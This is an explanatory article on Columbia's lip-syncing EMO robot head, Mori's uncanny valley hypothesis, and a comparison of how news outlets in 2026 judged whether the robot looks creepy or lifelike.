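# Uncanny valley reactions to Columbia's lip-syncing EMO robot

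## The EMO robot and the idea of the uncanny valley

EMO is a robotic head that moves its lips in time with speech and song. Engineers built it at Columbia University in New York, in Hod Lipson's Creative Machines Lab. Yuhang Hu led the work on its lips as doctoral research. When the university presented the talking face in January 2026, reporters and the engineers repeatedly mentioned the "uncanny valley", a proposed effect in which people like a figure less and feel more uneasy when it looks or moves almost but not quite like a human. Some reporters wrote that EMO avoids the valley, others called it creepy, and some did both in one article.

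### The head and its videos

According to New Atlas' *Lip-syncing robot watches your face to speak like you*, EMO is only a head, with 26 tiny motors under a flexible silicone skin. The lab deliberately gave the skin a slight blue tint. Cameras sit inside the eyeballs, and a small computer in the base controls the motors. The mouth makes no sound of its own, so EMO literally lip-syncs to a synthetic voice from a loudspeaker.

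Many talking robots do little more than open and close the jaw. In *Learning realistic lip motions for humanoid face robots*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe EMO's lip mechanism, which has ten degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. Two at each corner of the mouth let it draw back or push outward. Three more move the upper lip, two the lower lip and one the jaw. Older robot faces often move the skin with cables, which can only pull. EMO's linkages can also push, so the lips can pucker and press together into a seal. Magnets hold the skin to the linkages, so the engineers can take a face off, correct its fit and put it back.

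EMO's lips and jaw together have a total of ten degrees of freedom. Live Science's *Creepy humanoid robot face learned to move its lips more accurately* wrongly suggests that each of the robot's 26 motors has up to ten.

On 14 January 2026, *Science Robotics* published the paper and Columbia Engineering issued a press release, *A Robot Learns to Lip Sync* (2026). The engineers claimed that theirs was the first robot to learn from video how to move its lips for speech and singing, whereas earlier robots had followed rules that programmers wrote in advance. Five short films accompany the paper. One shows the face making the random lip movements used to train it. Another shows it pronouncing single words that Hu and colleagues chose for their difficulty, such as "papa", which makes the lips close and open twice in quick succession, and "blue", which begins with closed lips and then needs a long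 rounded vowel. A further film compares the method with cruder ways of driving the same mouth.

In one of the last two films, EMO mouths phrases in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian, Chinese, Hebrew and Arabic. The ten languages that Hu and colleagues describe as "unseen during training" are all of these except English. In the other film, EMO performs a song whose lyrics give a "metalman" a wish to feel. The Creative Machines Lab's web page, *hello world_*, lists the song as one of a dozen on the robot's debut album, under a heading that credits the robot with composing it. But Hu and colleagues report that they generated the song with Suno, an AI music service, and the robot adds the mouth movements.

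In these films, the most convincing part of EMO's bluish face is its mouth. *Columbia's EMO Robot Learns Realistic Lip Sync* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the lips round for vowels, close tightly and move smoothly from shape to shape rather than snapping between fixed positions. Science News Explores' *Would lip-synching make androids seem less creepy?* describes the lips as very lifelike but the head and eyes as still a bit jerky. Lipson said in the university's release that the team had particular trouble with hard sounds like "B" and puckering sounds like "W". Both sounds depend on lip shapes, sealing and puckering, that the team designed the mechanism to make.

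In March 2024 the same lab presented an earlier version of the head, then written "Emo". Evarts (2024) reported in *Robot, can you say ‘Cheese’?* that it could anticipate a person's smile by about 840 milliseconds and smile at the same moment. That version already had 26 actuators and a blue silicone face, but it had no voice. Hu told Science News, in *This robot can tell when you’re about to smile — and smile back*, that people lose interest when a robot talks with its jaw alone.

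### Mori's curve

The idea of the uncanny valley, by which people now judge EMO, comes from a 1970 essay by Masahiro Mori, a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology. He wrote it for *Energy*, a magazine that the oil company Esso published in Japan. Its Japanese title, *Bukimi no tani*, is closer in meaning to "valley of eeriness" than to "uncanny valley". For years English readers relied on a translation that the robotics researcher Karl MacDorman and a colleague had made in about an hour, as MacDorman recalled in Live Science's *Robotics' Uncanny Valley Gets New Translation*. In 2012 MacDorman and the writer Norri Kageki replaced it with a translation that Mori reviewed and authorised.

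In *The Uncanny Valley*, Mori writes that people tend to assume relations are monotonically increasing, meaning that more of one thing always brings more of another, as pressing the accelerator makes a car go faster. He denies that our feeling for robots works this way. His graph plots human likeness on the horizontal axis, up to 100 per cent for a real person. The vertical axis is *shinwakan*, a word Mori coined and the 2012 translators render as "affinity". Affinity rises with likeness at first, plunges below zero shortly before full likeness to form the valley, then climbs steeply to its highest point, the healthy human being.

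*Shinwakan* has no good English equivalent. Translators have tried "familiarity", "likableness" and "comfort level". MacDorman explains it as the sense of being in another person's presence, a meeting of minds, and its negative as the moment when that sense collapses. This involves more than liking, so anyone testing Mori's curve with a questionnaire first has to decide what to ask.

Mori placed familiar objects along the curve. A factory robot is near the origin because it has no face or legs and stirs hardly any feeling. A toy robot with a face, two arms and two legs is more than halfway up the first hill, and children grow attached to it. A realistic prosthetic hand is near the bottom of the valley. It may have wrinkles, veins and even fingerprints, and it looks real at a glance, but it becomes uncanny when someone shakes it and feels a limp, cold, boneless grip. A puppet from bunraku,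 a traditional Japanese theatre, is much higher on the curve than the hand, although its skin and size are less realistic up close. The audience sits at a distance, watches the whole figure and the movement of its hands and eyes, and becomes absorbed.

Mori's essay includes a separate graph for movement, with the same hills and valleys made steeper. A factory robot that is switched off is a greasy machine, but people begin to feel some affinity for one that moves its gripper like a human hand. Movement makes the prosthetic hand more unsettling. Mori imagines a craftsman who goes down to the workshop at night and sees the mannequins start to move. The lowest point on the curve is a corpse for still things and a zombie for moving ones.

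Mori described a robot similar to EMO, which engineers built for the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka. It had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face so that it could smile like a human. Its designer held that a smile is a sequence of deformations whose speed is crucial, and that the same smile looks creepy at half speed. A face can therefore form the right shapes and still look wrong because of its timing. This is a reason to take lip sync seriously but also to be cautious about it, since Mori thought a nearly human face risks seeming eerier when it moves than when it is still.

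Mori advised designers to aim for the first peak, where a robot has a moderate human likeness and evokes considerable affinity, rather than try to reach the second peak, beyond the valley. He was still giving this advice forty years later, telling Kageki (2012) in *An Uncanny Mind*, "I always tell them to stop there."

Mori did not base the curve on data. Its horizontal axis bears percentages, but he offered no way to measure them, and the essay contains no experiment or viewer ratings. There were no robots that looked human in 1970. Mori told Kageki that the idea was an intuition that grew out of a childhood dislike of wax figures and a similar feeling about the electronic prosthetic hands of the time. He said it was advice to designers more than a scientific statement. In the same interview, judging by eye, he named a Japanese humanoid, HRP-4C, as a robot that had crossed the valley, then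 added that it might still be a bit eerie.

Psychologists have since tried to supply the missing evidence, but Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015) called the results inconsistent in *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*. The curve is best read as a hypothesis. It may well describe something real, but nobody can use it to look up where EMO falls.

If better lips make EMO more humanlike, their effect depends on where the head already sits on Mori's curve. They would make it eerier if it is on the near side of the valley, but less eerie if it is already at the bottom or beyond. MacDorman (2025), in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, sorts Mori's cases into industrial robots, humanoid robots, androids (robots built to resemble real people) and people themselves, and assigns the risk of eeriness to the androids. EMO fits this scheme poorly because its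 blue skin and missing body place it with the humanoid robots, while its mouth is meant to be as realistic as an android's.

### Sync, likeness and comfort

The phrase "uncanny valley" has also changed meaning since 1970. In the Columbia release, it refers to the high standard people hold faces to. In an email to a reporter for The Debrief's *This is the Missing Link in Robotics*, Lipson used it to mean the creepy feeling of watching a robot that tries to look human but lacks something essential. By Lipson's definition, the obvious remedy is to find what the robot lacks and add it. On Mori's curve, however, adding a human feature can make the reaction worse.

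Much of the writing about EMO slides between three claims that need separating.

- **Sync:** the lips match the sound of speech in shape and timing.
- **Likeness:** the face looks and moves like a human face.
- **Comfort:** the face does not disturb the people who watch it.

Live Science's article on EMO states that the robot can move its mouth exactly like a human and that this "means it avoids" the uncanny valley, under a headline that calls the face creepy. The release makes a milder claim, that robots often look lifeless or creepy "because their lips don't move" and that this is about to change. But a robot's face can be creepy for several reasons at once, and fixing one leaves the others in place.

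Likeness, comfort and sync can easily occur without one another. Pepper, a commercial robot with a small mouth and big black eyes, made the Science News Explores writer smile, though nobody would take it for a person. Sophia and Ameca, two far more realistic robots, gave the same writer the creeps. A wax figure looks human but never speaks. BGR's *A Humanoid Robot Learned Expressions From YouTube, And The Results Are Terrifying* credits EMO with "perfect lip movements" in the same sentence that calls the video unnerving. "Perfect" is too generous, given the trouble with "B" and "W", but a viewer can praise the lips and dislike the face without contradiction.

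Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Engineers can test sync by filming the robot and comparing its lips with a target frame by frame, or by asking viewers which of several clips best fits the sound. Testing likeness requires people to judge how human the face seems. Testing comfort requires asking viewers how the face makes them feel or observing what they do in front of it.

Good lip sync makes EMO's whole face more humanlike only if the eyes, skin and head do not spoil the effect. Martina Mara, who studies reactions to humanlike robots at Johannes Kepler University Linz, told Science News Explores that people usually respond to "the overall consistency of the face" and not to one isolated feature. If so, lifelike lips under jerky eyes could even sharpen the mismatch. Whether a more humanlike face is also more comfortable to watch depends on where it falls on Mori's curve, if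 the curve holds at all. Lip sync may also affect comfort more directly, since badly timed lips could be unpleasant to watch on any face, human or robotic. Hu and colleagues suggest as much when they write that viewers would quickly notice lips left partly open on an "m" or a "b", and feel discomfort. Measuring the lips alone cannot show whether viewers feel that discomfort.

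## How the press reacted, January to August 2026

Most claims about whether EMO avoids the uncanny valley come from news articles. The articles with firm dates were published between 14 January and 10 March 2026, and nearly all the writers drew on the same two documents, the university's press release and the paper in *Science Robotics*. A writer's unease after watching the robot is one real reaction, but a phrase copied from the release shows only what the university wrote.

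### Words that came with the release

Reporters took most of their vocabulary from Columbia Engineering's press release. It describes robots in general, not EMO, as "lifeless, even creepy", their speech as "muppet mouth gestures" and their motion as "stilted, unnatural, and uncanny". The release calls EMO's own lip motion "far from perfect" and quotes Hu as saying "we are close to crossing the uncanny valley".

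Other articles made comparisons similar to the muppets. Jacobs wrote of "puppet-like mouth movements" in *This humanoid robot learned realistic lip movements by watching YouTube*, an article for the technology site TechSpot. De Boer described artificial lips moving "like broken marionettes" in *EMO Robot Learns Lip Movements by Watching YouTube Videos*, written for Gadget Review. Both writers probably took the image from the same release rather than making separate observations of how robots talk.

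Some outlets reprinted the release almost in full. ISPR, a society of researchers who study "presence", republished it on 3 February as *Columbia U. engineers build a robot that learns to lip sync* (2026). Presence is the state in which people stop noticing the technology they are dealing with, and in a note at the top the editor argues that a mismatch between voice and lips makes that state impossible. The editor also directs readers to a CBC News video report of 1 minute 39 seconds and an article by CNET.

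The Creative Machines Lab keeps its own list of press coverage, where CNET's headline is "This Lip-Syncing Robot Face Could Help Future Bots Talk Like Us", with no mention of unease. ScienceDaily presented a prediction as fact in its headline, "The breakthrough that makes robot faces feel less creepy". In the release, creepy faces were only "about to change". The list omits Live Science, BGR and VICE, which used some of the harshest words about EMO. But it also omits the friendly article in Science News Explores, so there is no clear sign that the lab filtered out bad reviews.

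### The first reports

Nautilus published the most careful article, and one of the earliest, on 14 January, the day of the announcement. *The Quest for the Perfect Lip-Synching Robot* (2026) ran with a subheading that such robots' mouths may move convincingly but "they're far from lifelike—for now". The article took its statements about the uncanny valley from the paper and kept their caution. It quoted the paper's claim that better lip shapes "mitigate some of the risks" of the effect, and the paper's closing judgement that the robots are "still far from natural, yet one step closer to crossing the uncanny valley".

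The Independent's *A robot learned to lip sync after watching hours of YouTube videos* appeared within days, since it dates the announcement to "Wednesday", which was 14 January. It opens with the claim that robots have "now mastered" lip motions, but later reports the team's admission that the motion is far from perfect. The Independent was more restrained about unease, writing that the eerie effect of robots' slightly wrong lips "could be about to change". The university's release has the same sentence without "could", so The Independent weakened the claim. It also never wrote that EMO had crossed the uncanny valley.

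Ticong, writing for eWeek on 19 January, put "Crossing the 'uncanny valley'" in a subheading. The passage beneath it is about the stiff faces of other robots, and Ticong never claims in the article that EMO has crossed the valley. Ticong did add a judgement not found in the release, writing that the match between lips and sound made the speech "feel deliberate, not mechanical". This praises the lip sync but does not address whether the face is pleasant to look at.

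Reuters reported that Columbia's engineers were "aiming to make humanoid robots appear less 'uncanny'", but offered no opinion on whether they had succeeded. Pakistan's Express Tribune carried the Reuters story, *Columbia engineers teach robot to lip-sync by watching itself and humans*, on 22 January.

Around the same time, the engineering site Hackster published a much more colourful piece by Bild, *The Robot That Learned to Talk by Staring in the Mirror*. Bild joked that doing the laundry would be better than living in "a house of horrors" with humanlike robots. This referred to the existing robots that EMO is supposed to improve on, though someone skimming could take it as a description of EMO. Bild makes only a modest claim about EMO, that crossing the valley "may start with getting the lips right". The line under the headline links the mirror practice to speaking "without creeping people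 out", which could be either the purpose of the practice or its result.

That ambiguity runs through the friendlier coverage, and some writers settled it in EMO's favour. Jacobs repeated Hu's "close to crossing" without comment and called the improvement in realism "unmistakable". De Boer went further in Gadget Review, writing that watching EMO work "suggests he's right". Gadget Review discloses that it uses AI to help shape its articles, so it is harder to know how much watching De Boer's endorsement is based on. ScienceBlog's *Mirror Training* ends with the thought that the valley "might finally have a bridge across it", and with doubt about whether anyone should cross it. New Atlas described the robot and passed no judgement on the valley.

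The last two dated reports came from smaller outlets. OKDiario's *They programmed a robot to watch YouTube for hours* (2026), published on 6 March, has "it's a bit dizzying" in its headline. The phrase refers to a robot learning something nobody had programmed, so it expresses amazement at AI more than eeriness. The article describes clumsy mouths as one reason many robots feel unsettling, and EMO as an attempt to solve this. ECOticias' *They had a robot watch hundreds of hours of YouTube videos* (2026) followed on 10 March and described the lip movement as "surprisingly natural".

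### Articles with two verdicts

Only Live Science and BGR wrote outright that EMO avoids the uncanny valley. They also called it creepy and terrifying.

Live Science used the phrase "Creepy humanoid robot face" in its headline, but the article's text never describes EMO as creepy or mentions anyone who found it so. The claim that EMO avoids the uncanny valley depends entirely on its mouth moving exactly like a human's, which the team's own account of the sounds "B" and "W" contradicts.

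BGR's headline calls the results "terrifying", and its first paragraph calls the video "unnerving". Two paragraphs later, the article says the method "avoided" the uncanny valley effect, which it defines as robots being off just enough "to evoke a feeling of uneasiness". These descriptions conflict, because an unnerving video does evoke unease. Perhaps BGR meant that something else in the face now causes the unease, not the lips, which would be a reasonable view, but the article does not make that distinction. The sentence about avoiding the valley follows one that begins "The researchers say", so it reads like their claim, but their own claims were weaker. Hu said the team was "close to" crossing the valley, and the paper's wording is "one step closer".

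BGR may have taken the word "avoids" from Live Science, since their definitions of the uncanny valley are very similar. If so, both outlets' use of the word comes from one reporter's inference, and BGR added no evidence for it.

VICE's January article was uneasy throughout. It opens on "something deeply uncomfortable" about how human robots are becoming, describes the Columbia experiment as "uncomfortably close" to blurring the line between humans and robots, and mentions "the freaky floating robot face" in a one-line aside. This discomfort is mostly different from the uncanny valley Mori described, which concerns figures that fall just short of looking human. VICE worried that EMO might succeed, because a machine that looks convincing without understanding anything makes faces a less reliable guide to whom to trust. That worry would grow if EMO became perfectly lifelike, even though Mori's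 effect would then no longer apply.

The Debrief's article is probably not evidence that its writer looked at EMO and was disturbed, although it contains what looks like the bluntest negative judgement. The Debrief wrote that "the team's creations still appear lifeless, or even unsettling" at this stage, and so invoke the uncanny valley. This wording closely resembles the press release, in which robots in general "look lifeless, even creepy, because their lips don't move". The writer most likely paraphrased that sentence and misapplied it to EMO. The article is otherwise admiring. It credits EMO with "leaps and bounds" over the robots on the market and includes an email from Lipson placing it "on the path to crossing" the valley.

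The clearest first-person report is in Science News Explores, a magazine for young readers. Its writer had been "creeped out" by Sophia and Ameca, but watched EMO sing and found that "it didn't trigger that creepy feeling". The comparison is small but useful because the same person reacted to all three robots. However, the milder reaction could be due to something other than EMO's lip movements, since EMO is blue and has no body, whereas the other two are designed to resemble real people.

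### The coverage side by side

The table lists the dated articles first. The undated ones all appeared after the paper was published on 14 January. "Own" means the judgement is the writer's and does not come from the release, the paper or an interview.

| Outlet | Date in 2026 | Verdict on the valley | Emotive words about EMO | Whose judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nautilus | 14 January | "One step closer" to crossing | "Far from lifelike—for now" | Verdict from the paper; subheading own |
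| The Independent | Within a week of 14 January | Eerie effect "could be about to change" | None | Release, softened |
| Ticong, eWeek | 19 January | "Crossing", in a subheading only | "Deliberate, not mechanical" | Valley from the release; praise own |
| Reuters | 22 January | Aim is to look less "uncanny" | None | Researchers' aim |
| VICE | January | None stated | "Uncomfortably close", "freaky" | Own |
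| Bild, Hackster | About January | Crossing "may start" with the lips | None | Own, hedged |
| OKDiario | 6 March | EMO "tries to solve" unsettling mouths | "A bit dizzying", about its learning | Own |
| ECOticias | 10 March | Goal is to soften the "uncanny" feeling | "Surprisingly natural" | Own |
| Live Science | Undated | "Avoids" it | "Creepy", in the headline only | Own |
| BGR | Undated | "Avoided" it | "Terrifying", "unnerving" | Words own; verdict perhaps from Live Science |
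| The Debrief | Undated | Still in it, but "on the path to crossing" | "Lifeless, or even unsettling" | Probably the release, misapplied; "path" is Lipson's |
| Science News Explores | Undated | Team "may have found a way" past it | No "creepy feeling" | Own |
| Jacobs, TechSpot | Undated | "Close to crossing" | "Previously unseen realism" | Verdict Hu's; praise own |
| De Boer, Gadget Review | Undated | Hu is right that it is close | "Almost supernatural" | Hu's, with own endorsement |
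| *Mirror Training*, ScienceBlog | Undated | "Might finally have a bridge across it" | None | Own, hedged |
| New Atlas | Undated | None | None | None given |

Apart from borrowed phrases, few of these articles contain evidence about how EMO's face makes anyone feel. BGR's writer found the video unnerving, VICE's was uncomfortable for partly different reasons, and the Science News Explores writer was not bothered. None of the three describes meeting the robot, and people may well react differently to it in person than in a short video.

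### Errors in the reports

Several articles contradict the paper or the release, and the errors do not all flatter the robot.

Live Science overstated EMO's abilities. Besides using the phrase "exactly like a human", it described the lips as synchronising "near-perfectly", whereas Hu and colleagues call the system's performance "far from perfect" in their discussion section. Its mistake about the ten degrees of freedom also makes the face sound far more agile than it is. Nautilus made a less important mistake about the same figure, attributing the ten degrees of freedom to the magnets that attach the skin.

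VICE wrote that the results "unsettled even the researchers", but the Lipson quotation it used as support describes difficulties with "B" and "W" and doesn't suggest alarm. The only personal reaction to a robot's face that Lipson describes in the release is that he can't resist smiling back when a robot smiles. VICE could have quoted the researchers' warning that people could misuse such robots to win the trust of children and the elderly, though that warning doesn't show that the face disturbed them.

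*Mirror Training* quotes Lipson as saying that "faceless robots will forever remain uncanny". He actually said that robots with faces will remain uncanny unless they move their eyes and lips properly. On Mori's curve, a faceless machine provokes little feeling and is far from the valley. The misquotation implies that giving every robot a face would cure eeriness, although a face is usually what creates the risk.

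Two outlets also overstated what the comparison by 1,300 viewers measured. VICE presented it as a test of "how convincing the result actually was" and OKDiario as a test of whether people "bought the effect". The viewers only chose which of three clips best matched a reference clip, so their votes for EMO's new method did not show that they found the face realistic or comfortable to watch.

The remaining mistakes have little to do with unease, but they show how quickly some of these articles were written. Lipson holds a chair named after James and Sally Scapa, and The Independent mistook the donors for fellow engineers who jointly promised that the robot would improve. The Debrief garbled the same title. Jacobs reworded Lipson's line about faces that move properly and attributed it to Hu. The release cites economists who expect "over a billion" humanoids within a decade, which TechSpot, Gadget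 Review and OKDiario changed to "billions". ECOticias counted eleven languages besides English instead of ten, and *Mirror Training* listed English among the languages on which the robot had never trained. ECOticias also said the reference video showed a human mouth, when it was a computer-made video of EMO's own face.

The most repeated detail, that EMO learned to speak by watching YouTube, comes from the press release. But according to the paper, the training relied on computer-generated videos.

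### Whether "creepy" is a stock label

Reporters described EMO in similarly strong terms in 2024, when it did not talk, so bad lip sync cannot have caused that earlier reaction. TechRadar's *Expression-matching robot will haunt your dreams* said that calling the 2024 version's expressions eerie "would be an understatement". It called the robot's sad look "cringeworthy" and its surprised look "haunting", and blamed the head shape, eyes and skin for landing it in the "dreaded uncanny valley".

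Press coverage in 2024 had also suggested that design improvements could make Emo less eerie. *A robot named 'Emo' can out-smile you by 840 milliseconds* joked that the silicone skin was there to make the machinery "a little less.. you know, creepy". Science News suggested that a well-timed smile could relieve some of the "awkward and eerie feelings" that slow robots cause, and reported that the designers had chosen blue skin to help avoid the uncanny valley. In 2026, the proposed remedy was better lip movement. Each improvement may have helped a little, but the least friendly headlines hardly changed their wording.

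Reporters used the same words for quite different machines. Live Science's article on EMO describes another robot head, which a Chinese company showed in October 2025, as "eerily realistic". *Live Hong Kong Concert Highlights How Creepy Humanoid Robots Really Are* (Baterna, 2026), published by SlashGear on 15 June, is about Sophia, which had sung three original songs with a university orchestra that April. The article mentions Sophia's transparent skull and "eerie facial expressions", and its headline describes humanoid robots in general as creepy. Tom's Guide's *Meet Moya, the AI that winks, smiles and walks* introduces a robot with a supposedly "92% human-like gait", and its headline includes the question "is this the uncanny valley?" *Humanoid robots are getting even creepier (this one can cry on command)* (Vătu, 2026), an Engadget article on a robot called Yansyn-X2, appeared on 27 September,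 shortly after the period covered here.

These robots smile, sing, wink, walk or weep, but they all look humanlike, and that seems to be enough for headline writers to call them "creepy". The word is therefore at least partly a stock label. It may still be accurate, since all of these robots might really give many people the creeps, but in a headline about EMO it adds very little to what readers could have guessed from a photograph. Reuters and New Atlas did not use it. The Science News Explores writer used it selectively, which makes that writer's reaction more informative than a louder headline.

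A headline may not reflect the feelings of the article's writer. SlashGear's tags for Baterna's article list a separate "headline approver" and give the source of the idea as Marfeel, a company that sells audience analytics to publishers. Engadget's tags for Vătu's article also list a headline approver. Live Science and BGR may not work this way, but a separate headline writer would explain why "creepy" appears above a text in which nobody is creeped out. Such headlines still show what editors expect readers to find interesting about a robot face.

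News searches for June to August 2026 turn up no new report on EMO, though they could easily have missed a small outlet. On 3 August, Popular Science republished *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, in which Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) described their own brain study of reactions to a different humanoid robot. People grew more suspicious of the robot when it made errors, especially when it was an expressive conversation partner. Although the finding concerns suspicion rather than eeriness, it gives a reason to doubt the assumption in much of the January coverage that more expression simply means more comfort. An expressive face may also make people less forgiving of errors.

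### Four readers

Readers' reactions are scarce. New Atlas' article drew four comments. One is a joke about a lip researcher called Lipson. In another, a reader asks for laws requiring robots to be painted a distinctive colour so that nobody mistakes them for people. That concern is close to VICE's, and the lab has already done something similar by giving its robot blue skin. In a third, a reader wants the face to have more range, including a tongue, flaring nostrils and bulging eyes.

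Only the fourth comment describes a feeling, and it has nothing to do with the lips. This reader saw "weariness in the eyes" and hope about to run out, and added, "I feel this in my soul." None of the four comments calls EMO creepy. But four people who chose to comment on a technology site are not a representative sample of the public, and the fourth may well have been joking.

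## What the researchers want, and how near they say they are

EMO's lip-syncing is part of a longer project to build robots that people can talk to face to face. The project, which Columbia Engineering calls Lipson's "decade-long quest", also covers smiling and gazing. Lipson and Hu consider the expressive face the "missing link" of robotics because much of the work on humanoids goes into legs and hands.

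### A face for conversational AI

Hu traces the work to 2019. In Yicai's *对话首形科技U航* (2026), a July interview, he recalls that the Columbia group began with a face that would learn expressions by itself, and wanted it to converse once machines had become better at language. Columbia Engineering pictured Eva, an early head, practising random expressions in front of a camera. By 2024 Emo could smile along with people. Evarts wrote at the time that large language models had made robots good at talking, but their facial expressions lagged far behind.

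Hu now wants to combine lip sync with a system such as ChatGPT or Gemini, which he says in the January release "adds a whole new depth to the connection" between robot and person. He also expects the robot's gestures to suit the conversation better as context windows grow and language models can take more of the earlier conversation into account.

The published experiments are far from the researchers' goal, because nobody holds a conversation with EMO in any of them. Hu and colleagues had ChatGPT write three test passages in advance, turned them into speech with another program and filmed the robot mouthing the words.

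The release lists entertainment, education, medicine and elder care as possible uses. Hu and colleagues add cognitive stimulation, and suggest that robots in elder care might slow cognitive decline. They argue that people may quickly lose interest or trust in a humanlike robot whose lips do not match its speech. They also point out that seeing a speaker's lips helps listeners understand speech, especially in noise, so good lip movement could help even people who don't care how the robot looks.

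In 2024 Hu told Science News that future robots could be a source of connection for lonely people, and imagined complaining with Emo about work at midnight. He told Yicai that people still meet face to face despite having phones, letters and video calls, which he takes as a sign of a basic human need.

### Lipson's argument for faces

Lipson's case in the release runs roughly as follows:

1. Manufacturers will soon build humanoid robots in huge numbers.
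2. These robots will have faces.
3. Unless their eyes and lips move properly, they will "forever remain uncanny".

If all of this is true, somebody has to solve lip movement, and EMO is a start.

Columbia Engineering says "some economists" predict over a billion humanoids in the next decade, an average of more than 100 million a year. It names no economist or study, so readers cannot check the assumptions. Pre-orders for a hyper-realistic humanoid from the Chinese maker UBTECH had passed 2,110 by June 2026, according to a headline in Gasgoo's *XiaoZhi Weekly News* (2026). That figure covers one company's product, not the whole market, but it is far below the predicted yearly average.

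Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at the consultancy McKinsey had counted about 50 companies that had each raised at least $100 million to develop humanoids. But it quoted Cosima du Pasquier, who co-founded a company working on robots' sense of touch, as saying the field has "a very, very big hill to climb".

Lipson's own timetable makes the figure of a billion robots harder to believe. In Lab to Market Leadership's *Why Great Labs Need Breadth*, a podcast interview from spring 2026, he called AI "basically solved" but said robot bodies were "decades behind". He expected engineers to solve physical intelligence in the early 2030s, but thought it would then take time to spread from one kind of work to another. Factories would therefore have to make most of the billion robots in the last few years of that decade.

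However, even a few thousand robots in schools and care homes would be reason enough to ask how their faces should move, so Lipson's conclusion doesn't depend on there being a billion. The forecast mainly affects how urgent the question is.

Lipson says, "There is no future where all these humanoid robots don't have a face." He seems to mean that all of them will have one, because he continues with "when they finally have a face". That is much harder to defend than the literal meaning, which is only that some of them will and is already true. He told The Debrief that most robots have no face today. A machine that stacks boxes at night has little use for one. Elsewhere in the release he says more narrowly that facial expression matters wherever robots interact with people. This is reasonable, though it leaves open what kind of face they need.

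Alexander Diel, a neuroscientist at LVR University Hospital Essen who did not work on EMO, gives some support to the claim that badly moving faces stay uncanny. He told Science News Explores that research links the uncanny valley to prediction error, the brain's response when it perceives something that doesn't match what it expected. Ayaz and colleagues found suspicion towards expressive robots that make errors, which also fits, although suspicion and eeriness are different reactions.

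But people's expectations depend on the robot's face. People don't expect a robot as cartoonish as Pepper to shape a perfect "w", so Lipson's warning applies best to faces that already look quite human. He also says "forever" without giving evidence that people will never get used to such faces.

Lipson also varies in how much of the uncanny effect he attributes to the lips. In the release he names both eyes and lips. He told Science News Explores that he had considered the skin and the eyes and concluded, "It's the lips." In an email to The Debrief, he called lip motion "half of the problem" because people look at a speaker's lips about half the time. Even if that figure is right, the inference is a guess, because a brief glance at lifeless eyes might disturb someone more than a long look at clumsy lips.

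### "Close", "on the path" and "one step closer"

Hu's "close to crossing" is the boldest claim about EMO's progress, but it is ambiguous. In the release it comes directly after a remark about how "we humans" are wired, and by "we" he may mean his own team or roboticists in general. Lipson's "on the path", in the email to The Debrief, is more careful because it doesn't imply that the robot is near the end.

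The paper, which both men signed, is the most cautious, since it pairs "one step closer" with "still far from natural". The supplement describes the survey of viewers as a check on whether the method is "a step in the right direction", rather than proof that the lips have reached a benchmark of realism.

Hu and colleagues want more degrees of freedom in the right places, more training data, and a training score that better captures the kind of match people care about. Human speakers usually begin shaping their lips 80 to 300 milliseconds before they make a sound. The researchers hope to reduce EMO's remaining timing errors by adding a module trained on aligned recordings of sound, video and motor commands.

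Hu has been less optimistic elsewhere. Ammon News' *China’s humanoid robot head startles viewers with lifelike facial expressions* reports that he told the *South China Morning Post* that robots will feel almost human in their interactions within ten years, but that making one exactly like a human is "very difficult". Ten years is a long time for a goal that is supposed to be close, though natural interaction involves far more than lips.

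In the Yicai interview, Hu said that any weakness in a robot face's hardware, software or even appearance limits the whole effect, just as a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. This agrees with Martina Mara's point about the consistency of the whole face.

In November 2026 Columbia published the first episode of *Moonshot*, a podcast in which Mike Massimino interviews Lipson. The summary by Columbia Engineering (2026) lists the topics as the difficulty of physical AI, how engineers and AI might design things together, and the nature of creativity. It does not mention EMO or the uncanny valley. Neither man appears to have claimed since January that EMO has crossed the valley.

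### Trust, attachment and blue skin

Hu and colleagues warn that people could misuse such robots to win the trust of children and the elderly, and that even a well-meant robot might create attachments that damage normal relationships. They want designers to guard against emotional manipulation and "overtrust", and consider people with cognitive decline to be among those most at risk.

These are largely the people the robots are supposed to help. Education often involves children, and the paper recommends elder care partly because of cognitive decline. A robot tutor or carer is useless unless its users trust it somewhat, so the team cannot avoid the danger by choosing other customers. Lipson says in the release that "we have to go slowly and carefully". Hu and colleagues propose no particular safeguard where they discuss the risks, and they do not say how much trust would be too much.

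Hu has presented robots as company for lonely people, while Lipson told Science News Explores that he worries about people connecting emotionally with a machine instead of with each other. Someone who spends every evening talking to a robot could be an example of either the benefit Hu hopes for or the harm Lipson fears. Yicai's headline quotes Hu as saying, in translation, that people will come to like AI and that nobody can stop this. If he is right, how designers use that liking matters even more.

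Lab members have given two reasons for EMO's blue skin, the lab's one visible precaution. In 2024 Hu told Science News that the colour might keep the robot out of the uncanny valley. If people think a robot is supposed to look human, he said, they "will always find some difference", but they can think of a blue one as "a new species". In 2026 Science News Explores reported that the skin is bluish so that nobody can mistake EMO for a person. The colour might therefore both make people more comfortable and avoid deceiving them.

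The colour is slightly at odds with the aim of lifelikeness, since the team wants humanlike lips on a face that nobody takes for human. The two can still work together, because people can tell from the skin what EMO is and use the lips to follow its speech. But the colour makes the talk of "crossing" the valley puzzling, because the far side of Mori's curve leads up to a healthy human being, and the lab chose a colour that stops EMO from passing for one. Hu's reasoning in 2024 was much closer to Mori's advice to stop at the first peak. If people turn out to be comfortable with EMO, it may be because the lab kept it out of the valley.

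What the robot says can also conflict with how it looks. In one passage ChatGPT wrote for the tests, EMO says that emotions and consciousness are beyond its capabilities. On the Creative Machines Lab's album page, the same robot sings that it is "a replica" and just wants to feel, and the lab describes the songs as being about "its experiences as a new robot". The album is presumably meant playfully, but a child might not realize that.

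### Whether the face should look human at all

Mara accepts part of the team's case. She told Science News Explores that a very humanlike robot can make interaction more intuitive, even for people without technical skills. But she objects that such a design encourages people to treat the machine as if it had human qualities. They may become attached to it and even care about its "well being". She thinks society should consider carefully whether it wants this.

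Lipson's comments in the same article only partly answer Mara's worry. He says people have feelings for puppies and teddy bears, "but at least they don't mistake it to be a human", and he does not want them to make that mistake with a robot. But people can fret about a machine's welfare even when they know it is a machine, so blue skin addresses Lipson's concern better than Mara's.

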